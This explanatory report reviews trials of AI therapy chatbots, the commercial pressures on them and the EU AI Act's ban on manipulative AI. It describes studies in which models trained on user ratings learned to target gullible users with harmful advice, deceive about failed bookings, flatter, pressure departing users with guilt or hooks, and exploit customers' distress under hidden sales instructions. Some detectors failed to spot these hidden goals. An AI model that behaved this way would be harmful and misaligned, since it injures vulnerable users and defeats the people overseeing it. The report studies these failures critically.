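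Comparing Therabot with a waiting list is useful because many people's real alternative is to wait. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, estimates that there are 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider. But the comparison can't show which part of the treatment worked. Besides CBT exercises, Therabot's users got daily attention, something new to try and a reason to hope. Participants in both groups knew whether they were getting Therabot, and they rated their own symptoms. Some people on the waiting list may also have put off looking for other help because they expected to get Therabot later.

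Jacobson also called the results comparable to those of gold-standard cognitive therapy with a human. The trial assigned no participants to a human therapist, so his comparison relies on studies of other patients. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial comparing AI-delivered therapy with an equal amount of in-person therapy.

Staff read Therabot's replies after it sent them. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct bad replies, such as medical advice. The trial therefore did not test a chatbot working without staff supervision. At the same rate, a company with 100,000 users would need to intervene more than 26,000 times over a similar period. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, said that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

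### Tougher comparisons

Researchers had tested simpler chatbots for years before Therabot. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* describes an early trial in which college students used Woebot for two weeks while a comparison group received only information. The paper gives an effect size of about 0.44 for depression and no significant difference for anxiety.

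Several teams have since pooled the trials. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* covers chatbots that deliver CBT, and *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* covers AI chatbots for depression more broadly. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a meta-analysis of 20 trials of generative AI. In the table, a negative number means chatbot users ended up with fewer symptoms than the comparison group. Where the range in brackets includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

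| What the trials tested | Trials | Effect on depression | Effect on anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBT chatbots | 10 for depression, 8 for anxiety | −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.17) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) |
| AI chatbots for depression | 11 | −0.46 (−1.02 to 0.10) | Not pooled |
| Generative AI | 20 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.02) | −0.14 (−0.31 to 0.02) |

These effects are much smaller than Therabot's. An effect of 0.21 puts the average chatbot user ahead of about 58 per cent of the comparison group. If PHQ-9 scores vary as much as the changes did in the Therabot trial, that effect is little more than one point out of 27. A stricter statistical method widened the range until it included zero, so even this small effect is uncertain. Yesil also reports that 14 of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias and only two had a low risk.

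An average can hide large differences between products. Results from the 11 trials of chatbots for depression varied so much that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from a very large benefit to a moderate harm. A company therefore can't use the average as evidence that its own app works.

Generative systems held people's interest better than rule-based ones and seemed more empathetic, but according to Yesil they did not produce a stronger therapeutic alliance than other conversational programs. Most of the benefit may come from ordinary CBT advice, which a workbook could also provide. To find out, researchers need to give the comparison group something equally engaging. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) did this in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a pilot trial that randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot,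 ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. But with about 60 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only a difference of at least about half a standard deviation, which is more than twice the average effect for generative AI.

A longer trial found no benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study of 400 Americans from racial and ethnic minorities who were pregnant or had a young baby. Half got a generative chatbot for maternal health, and the other half got a monthly children's book. After a year, the groups differed by a quarter of a point on the PHQ-9, a depression scale, and a tenth of a point on a similar scale for anxiety. Neither difference was significant. People who used the chatbot more tended to be more anxious, either because anxious parents had more questions or because the answers gave them more to worry about.

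This is weak evidence against AI therapy, because the chatbot did not offer therapy and many participants, who had joined because they were having a baby, probably had few symptoms to begin with. The result is stronger evidence against the idea that access to a sympathetic chatbot is enough to improve people's mental health.

Comparisons with human care are harder to find, and some test only part of a therapist's job. In Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, 263 adults worked through an online CBT programme and received written feedback from either a human or an AI. Psychologists reviewed the AI's feedback, so the trial tests AI as an assistant to a therapist, not as a replacement.

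### A good session and a good outcome

Researchers can have experts judge how well an AI conducts a session instead of following patients for months. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind done for Limbic, which sells AI therapy software. The researchers recruited 227 volunteers with concerns such as low mood or worry, none of whom reported being at risk of self-harm. Each volunteer had one live, unscripted session with a licensed CBT therapist, a language model alone, or the same model inside what Limbic calls a cognitive layer.

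Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), an analysis by a medical-device consultancy, describes how the layer screens each message for danger and passes people who seem at risk to a human. Otherwise, the layer estimates the person's state of mind, picks a CBT technique and gives the language model narrow instructions for the reply. Other models check the draft before the person sees it. The company tested the layer with GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3.

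Afterwards, 22 clinicians trained in CBT read the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session. They scored each skill from 0 to 6 on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to assess human therapists. Models inside the layer averaged 4.5 and bare models 3.2. The layered models also scored higher than the human therapists, with about three-quarters of their sessions above the cutoff for the top tenth of human sessions. Scores differed little among the four models when they were inside the layer. The volunteers rated the layered AI and the humans about equally.

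According to Emora Health's *AI Outperformed Therapists*, a care provider's guide for parents, this comparison included only six human therapists, and every session took place by text. Therapists who have to type cannot hear the client's voice and have less time to think about what to say. The study is good evidence that Limbic's software delivers better CBT by text than those six therapists did.

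A high score means that experts recognize good CBT in the transcript, but a person can have a good session without getting better. Owen, for example, might have a flawless conversation about his drinking and still wake at four the next morning. A single session with a volunteer can't show whether the person improved.

Rollwage and colleagues tried to fill this gap with records from 8,920 people who used Limbic's app in ordinary life. Among those with the most exposure to the cognitive layer, 52 per cent recovered, compared with 33 per cent of those with less. But nobody assigned them to more or less exposure. The layer is mostly active during structured therapy exercises, and people who are well enough to keep doing exercises may be recovering already. Some were also seeing a human therapist in England's National Health Service. Limbic's newer telephone service, in which clinicians supervise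 the AI's treatment of depressed Medicare patients, could produce better evidence if the company compares the patients' outcomes with those of a fair comparison group.

Other chatbots have done less well on expert ratings. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports on one that showed remarkable empathy but struggled to adapt CBT techniques to the individual. That is a serious weakness in a therapist, who needs the skill to see, for example, when a depressed man should just pump up his bicycle tyres this week rather than try to cycle more.

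Research on behavioural activation has a similar gap. Woebot's early trial combined it with other CBT techniques, so the trial can't show whether behavioural activation works alone. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-4o chatbot designed to deliver the treatment. They had it talk to artificial users and asked clinical experts to judge the sessions. This is a sensible check before depressed young people use the chatbot, but it can't show whether the chatbot would help them get out of bed and do a planned activity, such as a bike ride, which behavioural activation depends on.

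### Can software do motivational interviewing?

Researchers can measure motivational interviewing (MI) unusually precisely because supervisors already have a detailed manual for scoring human counsellors, the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code. Among other things, coders count how many reflections a counsellor makes per question and how many of those are complex, meaning guesses at unspoken meaning like the ones Dana's counsellor made. A good counsellor makes at least two reflections per question, and at least half of them are complex.

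In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) applied the manual to ten models at an addiction clinic in southern India. All ten reached at least fair overall scores on practice transcripts. They then took 34 transcripts of real sessions with patients and had the best three models rewrite the psychiatrist's words, leaving the patients' words unchanged. At least 96 per cent of the models' reflections were complex, compared with 39 per cent of the psychiatrist's. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on 26 of the 34 transcripts and the psychiatrist on seven.

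In one session, a patient describes his father gulping undiluted alcohol in the morning. The psychiatrist asks, "You didn't want to do that yourself?" The patient answers that he neither smoked nor drank until he had graduated. Gemini's version of the psychiatrist's reply is that this must be a disturbing image to carry around, and that his father had crossed a line for him. This is a fuller reflection and earns more credit, but the patient's next words answer the psychiatrist's question, so nobody knows what he would have said to Gemini.

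Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the models' lead may be an artefact of the scoring. Sometimes the most natural and helpful reply is "yeah", which scores no points. The psychiatrist's typical reply was seven words long, while the models' ranged from 27 to about 46. Patients who have to read that much after every remark might well talk less.

Models have scored lower when they had to run the whole conversation. Jha and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-4o held 45-minute sessions with actors and did not reach even fair competence. In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o with only a basic description of MI made about one reflection for every four questions. They trained a small model to draft a counsellor's private thoughts about the client before GPT-4o replied, which raised the ratio to 1.17 reflections per question, roughly a professional's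 level. The clients in this test were simulated too, and simulated clients tend to be unrealistically agreeable.

Developers at the University of Toronto collected 106 conversations between smokers and MIBot, a chatbot that uses motivational interviewing (MI) to move smokers towards deciding to quit. These conversations are a better test than the rewritten transcripts because the smokers could respond to what the software had said. But people who decide to quit may not manage it, so showing that a chatbot helps people stop would require a comparison group and a check on who is still smoking months later.

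*Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (Zeng and Nakano, 2025) reports the most awkward result for MI. Zeng and Nakano built a system that tracks a person's goals, problems, experiences and plans, and uses professional sessions as examples when choosing its next question. In a study with 192 crowdworkers, they compared it with other systems, including a much plainer version of GPT-4o that was given only five samples of MI dialogue. Each person exchanged at least 20 messages with one system about their diet or something else they wanted to change.

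The purpose-built system followed MI far more closely than the plain model did. Questions and reflections made up 87 per cent of its sentences, against 12 per cent for the plain model, which mostly gave advice. About a tenth of the plain model's sentences broke MI's rules, while none of the purpose-built system's did. Yet people reported feeling most motivated after talking to the plain model.

Zeng and Nakano suspect that these users were relying too much on fluent advice instead of thinking for themselves. That is plausible, and motivation felt right after a chat may fade by the next meal. But their system also kept asking questions when people explicitly asked for advice. A human MI counsellor would normally take such a request as permission to give it, so the users may have been right to find the system frustrating. The extra questions also did not consistently draw out more statements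 in favour of change. In conversations about diet, the purpose-built system drew out about four per session and the plain model two, but when people chose their own topics, both averaged 3.88.

The study lasted one sitting, so it can't show which system's users made changes afterward. Until a trial measures that, developers have no good reason to assume that closer adherence to motivational interviewing helps people more. Someone like Dana might do best with a chatbot that asks good questions and also answers the ones she asks.

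### Who was helped, and for how long?

The best evidence covers adults who have symptoms of depression, volunteer to try a chatbot and use it for a month or two. These people were not typical patients. About 60 per cent of Therabot's participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and people who sign up for a chatbot trial presumably like the idea of talking to one. Therabot's results for weight concerns apply more to prevention than to treatment because, as *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out, those participants were at raised risk of an eating disorder but did not yet have one. Limbic's volunteers were adults who had not reported a risk of self-harm. This evidence does not support leaving Maya, or anyone who is suicidal, alone with an app.

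It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. In the Therabot trial, the gap in depression scores held steady for the month after the daily prompts stopped, although people could still use the chatbot. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a 2024 review that found no substantial effect of chatbots on depression or anxiety at three months, and Yesil notes that few of the newer trials followed anyone for longer than that. Even if the benefit fades, two better months matter to someone who is depressed, and may provide the energy to find a job or a therapist. But a company needs to have tested for lasting change before promising it.

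Trials this size also provide little evidence about rare harms. If none of 106 users comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be almost 3 per cent, which would be alarming in an app with a million users. Larger studies have not settled how common such harms are. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers that lists 22 kinds of harm from chatbots, from false information to sycophancy. The reviewers could not establish how often the main ones occur.

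Newer models have replaced nearly all the ones tested in these trials, and they may well be better therapists. A good trial takes a year or more, so the evidence will always lag behind the product. Developers could shorten the delay by randomly assigning consenting users to the new version or the old one and comparing how the two groups are doing three months later. They already run similar experiments to find out which version people use more.

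For now, if Owen has a six-month wait to see a therapist, his doctor could reasonably suggest a well-tested app that staff monitor. She should also tell him to stay on the waiting list.

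## What happens when the AI serves approval, engagement or sales instead?

In a clinical trial, researchers decide what counts as success. Once a company sells the app, it also tracks how users rate each reply, how often they come back and what they buy. The company can optimize the app for any of these while keeping its therapeutic manner.

Nobody at the company has to intend this. Suppose its engineers compare two versions of the app. One says good night when Owen does, and the other asks how things are going with his son. The second version keeps people talking six minutes longer, so the company adopts it. After fifty such comparisons, the app may be very good at keeping Owen awake.

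### Training on users' ratings

After a language model learns to write, developers train it further by rewarding some replies and discouraging others. Paid raters often judge the replies, but users also do so for free when they click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated what might happen if developers relied on this user feedback.

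The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In the therapy conversations, another copy of the model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the thumbs-up conversations and away from the thumbs-down ones, then repeated the whole cycle several times.

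The simulated users brought problems such as drinking, gambling and violence. They wanted to carry on and gave high ratings to replies that supported them. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging them. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards wonders about taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model calls the plan clever and recommends watching the inventory closely so that nobody notices.

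That result is not very surprising, because every simulated user rewarded bad advice. Williams and colleagues then made only some users "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else suitable advice. In a follow-up experiment, both groups began with identical messages, so the model had to work out during the conversation which kind of user it had. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with others.

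Such targeting is hard to catch. Suppose a model gave harmful replies in three-quarters of its conversations with 2 per cent of users, and in none of the rest. A reviewer who read 200 randomly chosen conversations would expect to find three with harmful replies. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target 2 per cent of users.

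The remedies worked less well than the researchers had hoped. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to screen out bad conversations worked better in some settings but backfired in others. In a flight-booking task, screening stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but the model then learned to talk customers out of travelling. When the researchers let a model write out its reasoning before replying in the therapy task, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A chatbot's stated concern for Owen is therefore poor evidence that its influence on him is warranted.

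These experiments show that training on ratings can produce targeted harm, but they don't measure how often it does in real products. The users were simulated, the models were small and are now old, and companies normally combine ratings with other signals. A milder problem did occur in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that users found excessively flattering. OpenAI later said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably contributed. Ratings can also mislead when the user is honest and not gullible. Owen, for example, rates a reply at eleven at night, hours before he finds out whether following it helped him sleep.

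### Sycophancy and warmth

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, all by writers whom readers had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. The forum's verdicts are an imperfect standard for therapy, since a therapist would seldom tell a client outright that he had behaved badly. Still, the models endorsed 47 per cent of a set of plainly harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

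Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. After eight exchanges, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. One possible reason, given in the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), is that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Yet people trusted it more, rated its replies more highly and were keener to use it again. If Owen tells an app about a row with his son, he may give the highest rating to the conversation that leaves him least likely to ring and apologize.

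Developers have also been making their models friendlier, which may add to the problem. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to write more warmly while trying to keep the content the same. On average, the warm models' error rates on factual and medical questions were 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. The warm models were also about 40 per cent more likely to endorse a user's mistaken belief. They did about as well as the originals on most tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who checked only those could miss the change. Training some of the models to be cold and concise did not have the same effect.

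In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies did as much damage in a neutral, machine-like style as in a warm one. Together, the two studies suggest that training a model for warmth makes it agree more often, and that the agreement, not the warm tone, distorts people's judgement. An app could therefore be kind to Owen without misleading him, but its developer has to test for that. Both studies used models from the GPT-4o generation or earlier, and newer ones may flatter less.

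Telling a model to act as a therapist does not reliably solve the problem. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports an 18-month study at Brown University with seven peer counsellors who wrote instructions for chatbots to deliver CBT. The counsellors tried the chatbots on themselves in 110 sessions and met weekly to discuss what went wrong. The researchers also took 27 public transcripts of human counselling, had a model write the counsellor's replies, and asked three licensed psychologists to review the results.

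They identified 15 kinds of ethical violation, in five groups: ignoring the client's circumstances, poor collaboration, deceptive empathy, unfair discrimination, and failures of safety and crisis care. Poor collaboration included lecturing, imposing solutions and agreeing too readily. In one simulated session, a client felt that her father wished she had never been born, and the model replied that this was a very significant pain and a heavy burden. The psychologists objected because the reply reinforced her belief, when a CBT therapist would have helped her examine it. The same words might pass for a good reflection in another conversation.

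They used "deceptive empathy" to mean phrases such as "I understand", which imply a self that understands. Not everyone will agree that such phrases deceive a person who knows they are talking to software. The crisis failures are harder to excuse. When one simulated client wrote that she felt lonely and depressed, the model said it could not help and told her to talk to someone else, without offering a helpline.

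The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how common these failures are or whether human peer counsellors would have failed less often. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3. The clients in the transcripts were replying to a human, so they had no chance to correct the software. The study is most useful as a list of failures to look for in newer systems.

### Goodbyes that keep people talking

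Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. They earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which bring in more when people stay longer. Many of their users are young. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) cites a survey in which 72 per cent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52 per cent used one regularly.

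In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with an app and then say goodbye, 200 times for each of six apps. Across five of the apps, the chatbot responded with guilt, a teasing hint or other emotional pressure 37 per cent of the time, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used these tactics. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, so its purpose or its lack of paid features could explain the difference.

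The researchers tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| The chatbot's reply to "goodbye" | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| It says it needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
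| It is surprised that they are leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| It complains that it never got an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| It pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| It wants to say one more thing before they go | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Curiosity explained why people replied to "one more thing" after saying they wanted to leave. Anger explained much of the rest, as people wrote back to complain. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 per cent were polite about it, with some reassuring the chatbot. Guilt had no measurable effect, but these people had used the companion for only 15 minutes, and guilt might matter more after a year.

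In a further experiment, people who saw such messages felt more manipulated and were more willing to abandon the app. That gives companies some reason for restraint, especially with needy or coercive messages, which people resented most. Companies have much less reason to avoid "one more thing" messages, which kept people longest and annoyed only about 4 per cent of those who wrote back. These would also be the most harmful to Owen, because an app that says at midnight, "Before you go, I noticed something about your sleep," keeps him awake when he came for help sleeping.

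*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) calls these tactics "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship to get them to serve the product's interests instead of their own. It also reports that companies are finding ways to charge for the attachment, for example by limiting how much users can talk. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes a chatbot that appealed to "the love that we shared". Motivational interviewing (MI) also depends on a relationship, which is why it begins with engaging, but the therapist builds that relationship to help the client do difficult work and then leave therapy.

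In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain, among other things, how their companion chatbots make money from engagement. The order starts an inquiry and is not a finding that anyone broke the law. Italy's data protection authority imposed one of the best-known penalties that same year, when it fined Luka, which makes Replika, €5 million. The fine was for processing personal data without a proper legal basis and failing to check users' ages, not for seeking engagement.

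### Selling in a counsellor's voice

Someone who wants to sell to Owen could have an AI use MI to persuade him to buy, rather than just keep him talking. In Kong and Moon's experiment, five models agreed to use MI to sell diamonds and phones. The experiment also tested whether the models could recognize such misuse. Two people labelled each of the models' 150 answers as ethical or unethical, and Kong and Moon asked the models to label the same answers. GPT-4o, which had the most knowledge of MI, identified only 7 of the 88 unethical answers. GPT-3.5, which had the least, did best, with 56 per cent of its labels correct.

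The models had to judge whether a text was ethical without being told the MI founders' rule against selling, which may explain part of the poor score. Without that rule, a polite script for selling books is not obviously unethical. Kong and Moon's remedy, a prompt to reflect first on MI's purpose and ethics, supplied the missing context. With it, GPT-4o caught 61 of the 88 and gave ethical answers to 25 of 30 sales requests, up from 14. The prompt helped the smaller models less. Llama 3.1-8b got worse at telling ethical from unethical answers, and another small model still agreed to sell every harmless product.

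The remedy also works only if the business running the chatbot chooses to use it. That business writes the chatbot's instructions and can leave out the ethical reflection if it wants sales.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested what happens when a business gives its chatbot a secret sales target. They wrote 540 everyday decisions, some about health and wellness, and first recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended. They then added a sentence to the hidden instructions telling the model to get the customer to choose the other option. In one example, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts without a sales target, but when given one, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

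Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the business's option, and three Gemini models did so in roughly nine replies out of ten. Twelve models also used the customer's distress or money worries to support the push. Among the nine open models, exploitation was 6.7 percentage points more common when customers mentioned anxiety than when they said they felt calm, and 10.4 points more common when they mentioned money trouble. It was no more common when customers had nobody to talk to. The exception among the 15 was GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, which pushed the business's option in no more than 2.1 per cent of replies, however the instructions were worded. So developers can build models that resist such instructions, although two smaller OpenAI models in the same test did not resist them.

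These results matter more for therapy than for airline ticket sales, because therapy depends on disclosure. Owen can't get much help without mentioning his anxiety. Krook raises the same conflict of motives, between a person who wants emotional support and a company that wants profit, and adds that people become easier to exploit as they grow more emotionally dependent.

Reading the conversation afterwards may not expose the problem. Jiang and colleagues trained software to spot exploitative replies, and it was right 79 per cent of the time. It was harder to tell whether the business had ordered the model to exploit customers. When the model had instructions to hide its goal, detectors trained only on open sales pushes did little better than chance, though more varied training examples helped considerably. Customers' impressions are no safeguard either. In an earlier experiment that Jiang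 and colleagues cite, advisers based on GPT-4o with a hidden objective raised the odds that people chose the worse option at least fivefold, and people still rated the advisers as helpful.

### Who authorizes influence that nobody prescribes?

No clinician oversees a companion app or a general-purpose chatbot, so permission to persuade has to come from somewhere else. A developer such as OpenAI trains the model, a business deploys it with its own instructions, and Owen uses it. Jiang and colleagues note that developers train models to put the business's instructions above the user's. That priority doesn't give the business a right to influence Owen for its own ends.

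Owen can give permission himself, but only for what he knows about. When he opens an app for company, he agrees to a conversation, not to having his loneliness used to sell him a subscription, and when he says good night he withdraws his permission for that evening. It can even be unclear what service an app is offering. Iftikhar and colleagues describe a Character.AI persona called Therapist that claims to be a licensed counsellor trained in CBT, above a small notice telling users to treat everything it says as fiction. Users have had more than 40 million conversations with this persona. Because the page both offers and disclaims treatment, it is hard to say what they agreed to.

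Developers have tried to fill the gap by publishing rules for their models. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to be sycophantic and never to steer users to serve the model's own agenda. They count selective emphasis as steering. An October 2025 revision added that models should support users' ties with other people and not encourage emotional reliance on the model. Under the Spec, models may voice concern about a user's plans but should generally leave the decision to the user.

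Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, explains its reasons at greater length. It rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's rational agency. It also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Businesses may restrict what Claude does but may not turn it against the users it serves. Claude should care about people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and should not try to maximize engagement. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. This standard is sensible for someone who relies on Claude to write code but weaker for Owen, because months of conversation may shape what he endorses.

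Google's published rules have covered these subjects in less detail. Its guidelines for the Gemini app mostly list harmful outputs to avoid, such as instructions for self-harm. Since September 2025, its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers severe risks from advanced models, has also included testing for harmful manipulation. That addresses large-scale misuse of a very persuasive model more than a lonely person's habit of talking to a chatbot every night.

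All three companies reject manipulation in some form, but they differ in how much they say about ordinary dependence. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar positions on paternalism, despite their different styles. Both would let a chatbot tell Owen that whisky may be waking him, and neither wants it to nag. In practice, much depends on how the models are trained. OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that flattered users, even though its rules already prohibited flattery when the update was released.

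A developer's rules can't authorize therapeutic persuasion, because the developer has no standing to consent for Owen. A hospital can forbid its surgeons to operate while drunk, but it can't consent to an operation for a patient who is able to decide. A developer can forbid businesses to exploit Owen's distress, and it should, since it is often the only party able to stop them all at once. But the developer also profits from the product and can change its rules without asking anyone, which is one argument for the legal limits some US states now place on companion chatbots.

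The rules can still support Owen's own permission. If he knows that a chatbot is not supposed to keep him talking or serve a hidden sales target, he better understands what he is agreeing to and has grounds to complain if it does so anyway. OpenAI's rule on selective emphasis even depends on the person's permission to make sense in therapy. Dana's counsellor emphasized her reasons for change throughout their conversation. A chatbot that did the same to someone who had only asked for a wine recommendation would be pursuing an agenda that person never chose. Dana had agreed to talk about her drinking, so a chatbot could use the same words to help her reach her own goal, though preferably she would also know which way it leaned.

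## When does EU law exempt therapy from its ban on manipulative AI?

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulative AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Therapy influences people on purpose, sometimes in ways they don't notice, so legislators added a sentence to protect medical treatment. Most therapy doesn't need that protection, because the ban covers only manipulation that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

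### What the ban covers

The main ban is in Article 5(1)(a). In the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), officials divide it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
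3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts as a fifth condition. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators are likely to start from them.

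Suppose a chatbot talks to Dana about her drinking as her counsellor did, and repeats her reasons for change more often than her reasons for drinking. The second condition may well hold, because the Commission reads "subliminal" to include influence that works in ways a person is unaware of, and Dana does not know that the software is selecting which of her reasons to repeat more often. The third condition is doubtful, because she has spent the conversation thinking about her own reasons. The fourth almost certainly fails, because going without wine on work nights is far more likely to help her than harm her. The chatbot would therefore be legal under Article 5, even if some philosophers would call it manipulative.

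The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. The Commission notes that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learn them because they earn better ratings from people. Chatbots learned them in the second way, with simulated users, in experiments by Williams and colleagues. A company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken appropriate steps to prevent harm, but it would struggle to use that defence for a problem that ordinary testing would have revealed.

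One of the Commission's examples is a wellbeing chatbot meant to keep people healthy. Regardless of what the company intended, the ban applies if the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities to push them to exercise excessively without rest or water, and some of them can be expected to follow the advice and have a heart attack.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small harms add up. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't count as significant. The Commission does not list losing control over one's own decisions as a separate harm. A chatbot that covertly persuaded thousands of people to do something harmless, such as joining a choir, would therefore probably not violate Article 5, even if nobody had given permission.

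The Act also focuses on behaviour. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) urged legislators to cover preferences too, because a system could change what people want long before they act on it. Legislators did not add the word "preferences", but the Commission's guidelines partly fill the gap by including effects on opinions and beliefs and allowing for harm that takes time to appear. A change in someone's values still has to lead to harmful behaviour before the ban applies.

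### A separate ban for vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system must again materially distort behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. But a regulator need not show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, because the Commission considers that these vulnerabilities already reduce that ability. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot for people with mental disabilities exploits their limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products.

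This ban would cover Maya because of her age. A long-term mental illness can count as a disability, and the Commission says that temporary unemployment may qualify as an economic situation, so the ban could also cover Owen. Loneliness does not qualify because anyone may experience it, but Article 5(1)(a) can still apply to software that exploits it. That provision's harder test will therefore apply to many users of companion apps.

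### What Recital 29 protects

The sentence about therapy is in the Act's preamble, where legislators explain the articles in numbered paragraphs called recitals. *Recital 29*, on the European Commission's website, states that the two bans do not affect "lawful practices in the context of medical treatment", such as therapy for mental illness. Those practices must follow "the applicable law and medical standards, for example explicit consent" from the patient or a legal representative.

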